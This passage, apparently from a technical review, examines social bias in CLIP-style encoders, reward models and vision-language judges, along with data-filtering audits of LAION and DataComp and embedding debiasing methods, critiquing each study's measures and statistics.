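The last column, which comes from a separate test, shows a problem with the bias measure. LLaVA-1.5-7B looks the fairest but picks the better picture least often. A judge that gave every picture the same score would be perfectly fair by this measure but useless. PickScore has the opposite profile. Chen and colleagues found that it separates good and bad pictures by wide margins, which makes nearly equal scores rarer. Its low result on the bias measure therefore doesn't prove that preference training increased CLIP's bias.

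The results also depend heavily on the rating scale. These are the shares of nearly equal pairs for the four proprietary models:

| Judge | Scale 0–5 | Scale 0–10 | Five verbal grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 79.1% | 41.5% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 26.2% | 74.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | 56.9% | 36.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% |

Claude 3 Opus is the fairest of the four judges on one scale and the least fair on another, so a comparison of judges from this test means little unless it holds on several scales. The scale labels may be wrong, since another table in the paper lists GPT-4o's 66.6% under 0–10.

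None of the paper's three bias measures accounts for the direction of bias, so a judge that rates women as unlikely engineers can get the same result as one that rates men as unlikely engineers.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six of the judges, and three of them ranked the resulting pictures for bias. The generator trained on GPT-4o's feedback ranked first and the one trained on HPSv2.1's ranked second, although HPSv2.1 had the second-lowest share of nearly equal pairs among the six. The rank correlation between the test and the human ranking is only about 0.14, so the test has not been shown to predict how biased a generator trained on a judge's feedback will be. However, six judges are too few to establish that the two rankings are unrelated, and the fine-tuning used different instructions, which asked about stereotypes directly.

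Another audit reached a more favourable conclusion about scoring models. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested four aesthetic and preference scorers, including the LAION predictor, and attributes their preferences to picture fidelity. But it changed lightness by only up to 15 points on a 100-point scale, which is a limited test of racial bias because, as the paper acknowledges, a change in perceived race also involves hair texture and face shape.

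### Newer vision-language models

Recent tests of vision-language models mostly cover their judgments about people, not about the quality of pictures. For example, in *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o whether the person in one picture was more educated than the person in another. An AI judge that makes such inferences could use them when grading a picture of "a professor".

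*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) showed eight models 1,505 photographs of real faces and asked 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions contained enough information for an answer, but for others, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, the only sound answer was "Cannot tell".

| Model | Sound answers | Largest gap in unfavourable answers | Assigned a role or status without evidence |
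|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 0.4 points | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 0.2 points | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 65.8% | 1.2 points | 31.9% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 6.2 points | 99.0% |

The gaps between groups were small for most models, and the more common failure was answering when the picture didn't contain enough information. But even a gap of 0.2 percentage points can mean that one group gets unfavourable answers three times as often as another, if the rates are 0.1% and 0.3%.

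The faces in this test belong to different people, so groups can also differ in expression, clothing or picture quality. *StylisticBias* (2026) changes one visual cue at a time and measures the effect on how often a model chooses a favourable description. It tests six open models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and concludes that a few cues account for most of the social bias.

Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had models choose the best of three or four generated pictures for each of 300 prompts from CulturalFrames, then compared their choices with existing human ratings. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL picked the first picture 49% of the time, against 28% expected by chance. Changing the order of the pictures changed its choice for 60% of the prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it chose a picture that people had rated 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 out of 1, depending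 only on the order.

This model's choices had slightly higher stereotype ratings than random choices. But Seo could no longer detect the increase after combining the choices from three picture orders, or when using an 8-billion-parameter judge. The original order usually put the same generator's pictures first, so a preference for the first position could look like a preference for that generator's stereotypes. Any test of demographic bias that shows a judge several pictures at once needs to vary their order.

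The larger judge also chose better pictures than plain CLIP, but the smaller judge chose worse ones, so replacing CLIP with a vision-language model does not always improve the selection.

Researchers also use such models to audit other systems for bias, which works only if the judge's own bias doesn't distort the result. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) checked this with 30 human raters. On the same 500 edited portraits, the model gave higher marks for successful edits than people did. But its scores for changes in skin tone, race and gender were similar to the human scores on average, and the human scores also showed the main racial difference in skin-tone change. This makes it likely that the difference came from the editing systems rather than the judge.

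### None of the tests isolates the vision encoder

MJ-Bench, *VisBias*, *FairLens*, *StylisticBias* and Seo's experiment all measure a finished model's answers or scores. These results can show that a vision-language judge is biased, but not whether the bias came from its image encoder, its language model or later training. Comparing judges doesn't help much to find the source, because they usually differ in all three.

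An AI judge's bias could plausibly come from its language model instead of its image-text encoder. In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how vision-language models often follow the words of a question over the evidence in the picture. They study wrong answers in general, not social bias, but a strong link between "nurse" and "woman" in the language model could override the picture in the same way. They also report that earlier explanations conflict because it is hard to trace how the influence of language spreads through a model.

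VQAScore's racial ordering, which reversed between positive and negative prompts, has the same ambiguity. Ramos and colleagues joined ten encoders to the same language model and found no consistent transfer of bias to captioning and question answering, possibly because the systems converged during training. A direct test of judges would have each combination grade matched pictures, but no one has done this yet.

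### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues used the rankings from their user study to simulate how people's preference for attractive faces might affect a leaderboard.

Leaderboards often use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two competitors' ratings differ by $D$ points, the higher-rated one should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

After each vote, points move from the loser to the winner, with more moving when the win is unexpected. In the simulation, both sides started at 1,500 points, and a single vote could move at most 64.

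One side consisted of real photographs and the other of generated faces. From each group of four faces in the user study, the researchers took the less attractive of the two real faces and the more attractive of the two generated ones, then replayed the participants' choices in random order 10,000 times. In a second simulation, they used the more attractive real face and the less attractive generated one.

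| Selection | Mean attractiveness, real | Mean attractiveness, generated | Final rating, real | Final rating, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive generated faces | 34.1 | 67.9 | 1,438 | 1,562 |
| Attractive real faces | 63.5 | 53.7 | 1,506 | 1,494 |

The attractive generated faces led by about 124 points, which corresponds to 67% of the votes. When the selection was reversed, the real faces led by about 12 points, or 52% of the votes. The difference in attractiveness was also smaller in the second case, at 9.8 points instead of 33.8, which partly explains the smaller lead. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so realism seems to have helped the real photographs little.

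The simulation is less precise than its published standard error of 0.6 points implies. That figure covers only the random order of the votes, because all 10,000 runs reuse the choices of the same 47 people. Each person ranked 20 groups, which gives about 940 votes per selection. Even if all the votes were independent, the 52% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the narrow reversal could be due to chance. The reversal also depended on the instructions. Participants who judged aesthetics put the real faces ahead by 24 points, while those who judged fidelity put the generated faces ahead by 3 points.

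The selection probably also exaggerates the larger lead, because it used attractiveness ratings that participants gave after ranking the faces. Selecting the real faces they rated lowest partly meant selecting the ones they had just ranked low.

A live leaderboard also covers much more than close-up faces. If 10% of the votes between two otherwise equal generators are about faces, and one generator wins 67% of those, it wins 51.7% of all votes and leads by about 12 points. That lead could swap two closely ranked generators but would be unlikely to lift a poor one to the top. Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of distortion on existing leaderboards.

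### Circular evaluation

Evaluation becomes circular when developers grade a generator with the same model they used to tune it, or with a closely related one. This can easily happen because, as Abdel Magid and colleagues note, developers use reward models at several stages of building a generator.

Using a second reward model as the grader solves only part of the problem. Suppose the two models' scores are

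$$r_1 = q + b + e_1, \qquad r_2 = q + b + e_2$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b$ is a bias that both models share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are errors specific to each. If tuning on $r_1$ raises $q$ by 0.1, $b$ by 0.3 and $e_1$ by 0.2, the first model reports an improvement of 0.6 and the second an improvement of 0.4. The second grader leaves out the error specific to the first, but three quarters of the improvement it reports is still bias.

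The captioning experiment used the same model for tuning and grading. CLIPScore rose by three points after training, but gender errors also rose, which showed up only in a separate count. HPSv2.1 likewise gave higher scores to optimised pictures of "an unattractive face" even as the faces became more attractive.

Mannering and colleagues also give an example of several graders making the same mistake. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, to make an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. Then they gave a blurred copy to the much newer GPT-Image-2 and asked for an unattractive face, which came out without obvious flaws. All four reward models preferred the older generator's picture when scoring both against "a photo of a face":

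| Reward model | Attractive face with flaws | Unattractive face without obvious flaws |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| PickScore | 20.52 | 20.03 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| MPS | 9.23 | 7.55 |

This is a single, hand-picked pair, but it shows why agreement among reward models is weak confirmation. ImageReward is built on BLIP, yet it agreed with the CLIP-based models, perhaps because the models were trained on ratings from people with similar tastes. Using a different encoder is therefore not enough to make a grader independent.

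*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that vision-language judges tend to give their own picture captions higher scores, and that LLaVA-1.5 favours captions by other LLaVA models. A panel of several models showed less of this bias. Related models can share encoders, language models and training data, so these results don't show which of these causes the bias.

Test data can make an evaluation circular too. MJ-Bench took its image pairs for prompt fit from Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageReward's dataset, then used them to test PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. If the pairs included examples these three models were trained on, the models had an advantage over the vision-language judges.

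## Audits of training data and the filters that select it

Dataset makers also use image-text encoders to select training data. For datasets such as LAION-5B and DataComp, they used CLIP to filter billions of captioned pictures from the web. Generators and encoders trained on such a dataset don't learn from the discarded pictures, so bias in CLIP's scores can affect these models even if they don't contain CLIP.

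### How the filters work

A CLIP filter keeps pictures whose captions seem to fit them:

1. A program searches archived web pages for pictures with alt text, the description that a website provides for people who can't see the picture.
2. It downloads the pictures and does some basic cleaning, such as removing duplicates, tiny pictures or sexual content.
3. CLIP embeds each picture and its text, and the program computes the cosine between them.
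4. The program keeps the pair if the cosine is above a cut-off and discards it otherwise.

The CLIP similarity cut-off was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the English part of LAION-5B. DataComp kept the top 30% of its raw collection, called CommonPool. That meant a cut-off of 0.281 with CLIP ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with ViT-L/14, so a cut-off is hard to interpret without knowing the encoder. LAION-5B was stricter and kept roughly 12% of about 50 billion pairs.

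Some filtering is useful, since much alt text is just "blank" or describes something other than the image. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that filtering with a pre-trained model can improve what an encoder learns, and argues that many mismatches between images and captions are random. Even so, the filter's own mistakes may be systematic.

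An aesthetic filter selects images without using their captions. LAION ran its aesthetic predictor, which scores images from 1 to 10, on the images in LAION-5B that had English captions. These images had already passed a CLIP filter. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Stability AI used the resulting LAION-Aesthetics dataset to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

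### Who passes the CLIP filter

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong and colleagues used ViT-L/14 to repeat DataComp's filtering on 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool. They defined a group's pass rate as the share of its pairs that the filter kept.

CommonPool doesn't record who is in the pictures, so its auditors inferred groups in several ways. They searched captions for identity words and ran Amazon's face recognition service on 100,000 pictures, about 11,000 of which showed exactly one face. They also compared those faces with portraits from the Chicago Face Database in CLIP's embedding space. For language and region, they used a language detector, web domains and server locations.

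| Group | Identified by | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | | 30% |
| Captions with "woman" or "women" | Keyword | 61% |
| Men's faces | Similar portraits | 27.6% |
| Women's faces | Similar portraits | 24.9% |
| Black men's faces | Similar portraits | 35% |
| Black women's faces | Similar portraits | 29% |
| English captions | Language detector | 48% |
| Captions in other languages | Calculated from the rows above | About 20% |

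Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions with other identity words. Text filters for offensive language behave similarly, although CLIP was not trained to detect such language.

Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" when a group that is already rare in the raw data also passes the filter less often. Amazon's service labelled 41.3% of the faces as female before filtering and 37.9% afterwards. Women aged 20 and over were rarer than men of that age and passed less often, but among people under 20, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men and passed more often.

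The results for race fit the pattern less well. White people made up 66.8% of the faces, yet Black and Latino faces passed filtering more often than White ones. Only the results for Asian faces, which passed least often, fit the idea that filtering amplifies exclusion. The labels for the faces came from CLIP embeddings, and the labeling method correctly identified only 65% of Latina women in held-out portraits.

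The filter also treated captions containing the same word differently depending on which gender they mentioned. Captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often if they also had a word for women, and captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they had a word for men. A simple count of men and women would not show these caption-dependent gaps. However, these words come from lists of the 20 largest differences in each direction, and some appeared in just over 100 captions. With 50 captions for each gender, chance would typically produce a difference of about 10 percentage points. The list for men also includes "Texas" and "comfortable", which suggests that some of the differences are noise.

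### Language and caption quality

Language explains much of the exclusion of non-Western data. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so the model has little basis for matching a Hindi caption to its picture. English captions make up 35.5% of all captions in CommonPool and, estimated from their pass rate, about 57% of those that pass the CLIP filter.

The differences between regions shrank when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions. Some non-Western regions then had high pass rates, though many still had low ones. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) separates language from content more directly by translating all the captions in a crawl of 128 million image-text pairs into English.

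Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested how filtering data with CLIP affects encoders trained on it. They trained encoders on 5 billion English pairs chosen by CLIP and on a random sample of 5 billion English pairs from the same web data. After 30 billion training examples, error with the filtered data was slightly lower on ImageNet (23.9% versus 24.3%) and much lower on bird species (22.0% versus 27.4%). But filtering worsened results on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects and landmarks from around the world, and on fairness measures.

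Both datasets were English, so the loss of other languages can't explain this result. It is the best evidence here that filtering itself narrows what the next encoder learns. The experiment complements *No Filter* (2024), which found that restricting training data to English particularly hurt accuracy for low-income and non-Western communities.

Caption quality is harder to rule out as an explanation. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups may appear more often on websites with good alt text, which would raise those groups' pass rates even if the encoder were unbiased. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. If they show few older women, that alone could lower older women's pass rate.

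Researchers could test whether a gap in the filtered data comes from the captions or the encoder by having one model write new captions for all the pictures and then running the filter again. If the gap disappeared, it would have come from the original captions. The filtered dataset is skewed in either case, but correcting the encoder wouldn't fix a gap caused by poor captions.

### What the aesthetic predictor keeps

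Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the captions of pictures above 6.5 with those in the whole LAION-Aesthetics dataset. They measured the difference by pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{term in caption} \mid \text{score} \ge 6.5)}{P(\text{term in caption})}$$

A value of 0 means a term is as common above the cut-off as in the whole dataset. For "Latino" and its variants, the value was −0.95. If the value is a natural logarithm, these terms were 39% as common above the cut-off as in the whole dataset.

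"Woman" and "women" had the highest value of the identity terms, while terms for men and LGBTQ+ people had negative values. Above the cut-off, captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians more often than expected, and Jews or Muslims less often. Of the high-scoring pictures, 15,706 had "woman" or "women" in the caption, 102 had "gay", 9 had "transgender" and none had "non-binary".

The advantage for women is consistent with the face-editing experiment, in which the predictor appeared to score feminine faces higher. But a caption analysis can't show that gender itself raises the score. Pictures captioned "woman" may more often be studio portraits, which the predictor scores highly. The audit also starts from pictures that scored at least 4.5, so it doesn't cover the pictures that the first cut-off removed.

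Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's training ratings to three sources. About 60% of the 428,632 pictures came from an English-language photography contest site, 34% were AI-generated and rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and 6% contained logos or text and were rated by 18 volunteers. The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of that group's ratings. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, chose the model's design and the mix of data largely by his own taste.

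The predictor may also have learned from the contest ratings to give grim subjects lower scores. Members rated each picture within a theme, and pictures for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, but the predictor is not given the theme. This could help explain the low scores of pictures captioned "Muslim" if those pictures come more often from news about conflict.

These ratings are a plausible source of the bias, but so is the predictor's frozen CLIP encoder.

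### Art: culture or medium?

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 pictures of objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The researchers describe this as an "imperial gaze", in which Western taste sets the standard.

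The medium may explain much of the result. The predictor prefers flat, realistic pictures, and many of the museum's non-Western objects are three-dimensional.

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Score of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
| European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 |
| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
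| Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

European sculpture has almost the same median score as art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. None of the 6,191 pictures of art from those regions reached 6, but this is weak evidence of a cultural bias, because only about two would have done so at the European sculpture department's rate. Islamic art reached 6 more often than European sculpture did. A fairer test would compare cultures within one medium, such as Persian and European book illustrations.

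The predictor's preference for realism is much clearer. In WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western paintings, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted French city scenes, scored at least 6.5. Only 1 of 762 works by Picasso and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Taylor and colleagues also see a "male gaze" in the predictor's higher scores for pictures of women. But only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits, which doesn't support a simple version of that idea.

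A filter with these preferences can narrow the range of styles a generator learns, even among Western artists.

### Does filtered data make encoders more biased?

The audits show what filters remove, but not how training on the remaining data affects an encoder. Ghate and colleagues studied 131 CLIP models to find which features of a model predict its scores on 26 embedding association tests. Their regression included the model's size and architecture, the size of its training dataset, and the dataset's family. Only the dataset family was a significant predictor.

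They compared every family with CC12M, a dataset of 12 million pairs whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word for "person". The coefficients give the average difference in effect size $d$:

| Dataset family | Coefficient | How the pairs were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | A network trained to filter data |
| CommonPool | 0.399 | Several filtered versions |
| DataComp | 0.360 | Filters including CLIP |
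| OpenAI's CLIP data | 0.351 | Search queries |
| LAION | 0.333 | CLIP filter |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that sophisticated filters, especially learned ones, tend to make bias worse. DFN fits that conclusion better than the other families do. LAION, which used a CLIP filter, has a slightly lower coefficient than OpenAI's original data, which did not. The 0.608 figure also exaggerates the contrast because it compares DFN with the dataset expected to show the least bias; the difference between DFN and LAION is 0.275.

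The coefficient doesn't measure only social bias. Eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. Better encoders probably separate these categories more cleanly, which would raise the coefficient. Those eight tests couldn't plausibly account for the whole coefficient, since each would have to rise by about 2. Higher scores on the gender tests favour women, so a higher score doesn't always mean stronger prejudice against the disadvantaged group.

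The study is also observational. Its 131 models come from different projects, and the regression doesn't account for how long each model trained. It treats each model's 26 results as separate observations, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than it appears. The datasets may also differ in their websites, languages and captions, any of which could affect bias.

Wang and colleagues showed that unfiltered data isn't neutral. Their encoders trained on raw web data preferred the label "Male" to "Female" for about 85% of random ImageNet pictures. To measure a filter's own effect on gender bias, researchers would need to train the same encoder on equal numbers of pairs from the unfiltered and filtered versions of a dataset, then give both resulting encoders the same association tests.

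### Bias and accuracy

Ghate and colleagues also correlated the association scores with accuracy on 35 standard tasks. For flowers and insects, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, depending on whether the test used pictures, text or both. For instruments and weapons, they ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

In the social tests, by contrast, the correlation for race was 0.35 when both the groups and the attributes were images, and most of the other correlations for race and age were not significant. For gender, the correlation was −0.27 in the text-only test and −0.51 when the groups were images and the attributes were text.

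The paper interprets the correlations as a sign that optimising for accuracy can amplify bias. That is a reasonable concern for race in pictures, but the strongest correlations are for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. It is hardly a defect for a model to reflect that people find flowers more pleasant than insects. The negative correlations for gender mean that more accurate models favoured women less. Since the average association favoured women, some of these models may have been closer to neutral.

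A shared cause could explain the positive correlations. Cleaner captions might both improve accuracy and make any association in the captions easier to learn. An encoder could become more biased even if the filter didn't favor stereotyped pairs.

### How closely models follow their data

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined the training data in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used a detector to find people in the pictures and kept about 200 million detections that were large enough to label. Three vision-language models labelled samples for perceived gender and race. The researchers then trained classifiers on the examples where the models agreed, and used those classifiers to label the rest.

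In a check on 648 pictures, the classifiers never confused men with women. For race, their agreement with two human annotators was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654, so the race categories themselves cause much of the disagreement.

About 42% of the people detected in LAION-400M were labelled as men and 35% as women. In images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, the share of Black people 51% higher and the share of White people 22% lower. An encoder trained on these image-text pairs could learn such associations even if its training added no bias. But LAION-400M contains only pairs that passed a CLIP filter, so it is unclear from these numbers whether the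 associations came from the web or from the filter.

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well the data predict gender bias in models. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor", they took the pictures captioned with that word that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with how much closer a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight line explained 71% of the variation when those pictures came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% when they came from two other collections.

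They found a similar relationship in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 when they measured the share of women among the generated pictures. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation.

These percentages describe how well the data predict differences between words, not how much of a model's total bias the data caused. If a generator drew 20 percentage points fewer women for every word than its training data contained, the line could still explain 100% of the variation. The unexplained part isn't necessarily amplification, because it includes measurement noise and indirect links between words. For Stable Diffusion, the slope of the line would be more informative, since both axes show a share of women. A slope above 1 would mean the generator exaggerates the differences in its data.

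Stereotypes that are common across the web could also produce much of the correlation. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, yet the LAION-400M counts predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Comparing these counts with the biases of models trained on entirely different data would show how much of the correlation is specific to one dataset. For race, Girrbach and colleagues found no clear result because too few captions paired the category words with people who weren't White.

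### From one encoder to the next

A biased encoder may select data that makes the next encoder biased, which then selects data for another. The first link already exists: OpenAI's CLIP filtered LAION-2B, and LAION-2B trained the OpenCLIP encoder inside PickScore and HPSv2. Whether bias grows with each round depends on how strongly one encoder's bias affects the next. As a rough model, let $g_n$ be the score gap between two groups in encoder $n$:

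$$g_{n+1} = a + c\,g_n$$

Here $a$ is the gap an encoder would learn from unfiltered data, and $c$ is the fraction of the previous encoder's gap that the filter adds. With $a = 0.10$ and $c = 0.3$, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.13, then to 0.139, and levels off at about 0.143. It grows without limit only if $c$ is 1 or more. None of the audits measures $c$.

In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) followed such a chain over several rounds. They trained a small CLIP model on 11.49 million pairs, used it to select the best 30%, and trained a new model from scratch on the selection. They then used each new model to select again from the full collection. The four models' average scores on 38 tasks were 13.5, 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6. The shrinking gains suggest that the selection was settling down, at least in its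 effect on accuracy. The study did not measure social bias, but running association tests on each of the four models would take little compute and provide an estimate of $c$.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tracks bias over repeated rounds in which a model labels new examples and its successor trains on those labels along with some human labels. In one experiment, retraining on the growing dataset improved accuracy but also increased bias. This makes a similar result for filters more plausible, although a filter changes which examples remain without changing their captions.

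Nicolicioiu and colleagues recognise the risk that a model selects only pairs that are already easy for it. Their main method therefore keeps the whole dataset and gives the selected pairs double weight, so the next model can still learn from pairs that the previous one rejected. Double weighting would also distort demographics less than ordinary filtering, which multiplied the ratio of men's to women's faces by about 1.15 in the CommonPool audit. With the same pass rates, double weighting would multiply it by only about 1.03.

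Keeping all the training data but giving more weight to the pairs a filter selects doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In longer training runs, a model trained on everything averaged 19.0, while one trained only on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP averaged 17.3. A model trained on everything, with the selected pairs given double weight, averaged 19.6.

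## How bias is removed from an embedding

Researchers have tried to remove bias from image-text encoders before other systems are built on them. Most methods keep the encoder frozen and change its embeddings or the texts it receives. Others change the encoder's training data.

Researchers usually test a correction on zero-shot classification (sorting pictures by label) and retrieval, the two things CLIP can do without further training. Recall measures how often the right picture for a caption appears among the top few results. Skew, as in the comparison of ten encoders, is the logarithm of the ratio of the most favoured group's share of the top results to its share of the collection. If the collection has equal numbers of men and women, a skew of 0.2 means that one gender makes up about 61% of the top results.

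### Projecting out a direction

Projection removes the part of an embedding that lies along an attribute's direction. Suppose the first coordinate stands for gender, and a picture of a man has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a picture of a woman has (−0.6, 0.8), and the text "a doctor" has (0.28, 0.96). The dot product with the text is 0.936 for the man's picture and 0.600 for the woman's. Setting the first coordinate of both pictures to zero gives (0, 0.8), and rescaling that to length 1 gives (0, 1). Both pictures then score 0.96.

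We can add a third coordinate for hair length, which varies with gender in these two pictures. The picture embeddings become (0.6, 0.768, 0.224) and (−0.6, 0.768, −0.224), and the text embedding becomes (0.28, 0.922, 0.269).

| Embedding | Man's score | Woman's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates, original | 0.936 | 0.600 | 0.336 |
| Two coordinates, gender deleted | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0 |
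| Three coordinates, original | 0.936 | 0.480 | 0.456 |
| Three coordinates, gender deleted | 0.960 | 0.809 | 0.151 |

A third of the gap remains, and a classifier could still use the sign of the third coordinate to tell the pictures apart. Hair length's contribution to the gap grew from 0.120 to 0.151, because restoring the vector's length divides the remaining coordinates by 0.8.

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, find the direction with words, so they need no labelled pictures. They embed prompts that name the attribute, such as "a photo of a male", and put the embeddings in the columns of a matrix $A$. Then they multiply each text embedding by

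$$P_0 = I - A(A^TA)^{-1}A^T$$

They leave the picture embeddings alone. In principle that is enough, since a dot product has no gender term if either vector lacks one.

A handful of prompts describes the direction only roughly, so Chuang and colleagues add a calibration step. It uses pairs of prompts that should coincide once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". With $d_k$ for the difference between the two embeddings of pair $k$ and $n$ for the number of pairs, they look for the matrix $P$ that minimises

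$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|P d_k\|^2 + \|P - P_0\|^2$$

The first term is small when the two prompts of each pair end up close together, and the second keeps $P$ near the plain projection. The solution is

$$P = P_0\left(I + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k d_k^T\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse shrinks an embedding along the directions in which the pairs differ. For a single pair 0.2 apart and the default $\lambda$ of 1,000, it shrinks the embedding's component along that direction to 1/41 of its length.

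The results depend on the encoder. On FairFace, with queries such as "a photo of a smart person", calibrated projection halved the gender skew of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 0.206 to 0.102, but lowered that of ViT-L/14 only from 0.206 to 0.200. For race, the larger model improved more, from 0.768 to 0.461. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) lists a gender skew of 0.349 for ViT-L/14 after projection without calibration, well above the original.

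Chuang and colleagues also used ViT-L/14 to classify the celebrity photographs in CelebA by hair colour. Calibrated projection raised accuracy for the combination of hair colour and gender with the lowest accuracy from 72.8% to 76.1%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%.

### One direction is rarely enough

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, measured how much gender information remains in embeddings after deleting one direction. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender from ViT-B/32's embeddings of FairFace pictures, deleted the direction it used, trained a new classifier on what remained, and repeated the process.

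| Directions removed | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 94.7% |
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 5 | 67.7% |
| 10 | 59.3% |

Removing gender hardly affected guesses about race or age, but removing ten "directions" for age lowered gender accuracy to 55.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. This was a larger drop than removing gender itself caused. One round of removal for nine age groups can delete up to nine dimensions, which may explain the larger drop.

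An older approach, SFID, replaces the coordinates that best predict gender with neutral values. After it replaced 100 of the 512 coordinates, gender could still be read from the embedding 94.0% of the time. Many coordinates also carry information about several attributes. Of the 100 most informative about gender, 37 were also among the 100 most informative about race.

Removing five directions cut ViT-B/32's gender skew on the captioned photographs of Flickr30K from 0.172 to 0.070. The right picture also came first slightly more often (59.7% against 58.9%). SFID achieved a similar skew of 0.074 but left gender almost fully readable by a classifier. A classifier's accuracy at reading gender is therefore a poor guide to skew, which depends only on the directions of the test queries relative to gender.

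Classification improved less. On FACET, a collection of photographs of people in 52 occupations and similar roles, the average difference in how often men and women received each label fell from 11.6 to 9.9 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 51.3%. If the collection contains, say, more male than female soldiers, the difference between men and women can't reach zero without causing errors.

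### Prompts trained against an adversary

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) puts two learned vectors in front of every text query and leaves both encoders unchanged. A small separate network, the adversary, predicts the gender of the person in a picture from only the picture's scores for a set of queries such as "a photo of a good person". Training adjusts the two vectors to make the adversary's predictions fail.

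The easiest way to defeat the adversary is to give every picture the same score, which would make CLIP useless. Berg and colleagues therefore add CLIP's own contrastive loss on captioned pictures, so the vectors minimise

$$-L_{\text{adversary}} + \lambda L_{\text{contrastive}}$$

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Gender skew on FairFace | Recall on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| Vectors trained against the adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
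| Vectors trained on the contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
| Both | 0.113 | 88.5% |

The combined version seems to improve fairness, but its gain in recall comes from the contrastive training, which used pictures from the same source as the recall test. That training alone raised recall to 90.6%, and adding the adversary lowered it by about two points. ImageNet accuracy fell by about 1%.

The vectors transferred unevenly between face datasets. Training them on FairFace cut skew on UTKFace by 37%, but training them on UTKFace cut skew on FairFace by only 8%. Vectors trained on gender also reduced racial skew by 40%. These figures appear to come from the version without the contrastive loss, which had lost a quarter of its recall.

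### Kernel methods and non-linear traces

Projection removes only linear differences between groups. If one group sits at both ends of an axis, the other sits in the middle, and their averages match, projection removes nothing. Berg and colleagues decided against editing embeddings, citing a 2019 study of word embeddings in which gender remained visible in the distances between supposedly neutral words.

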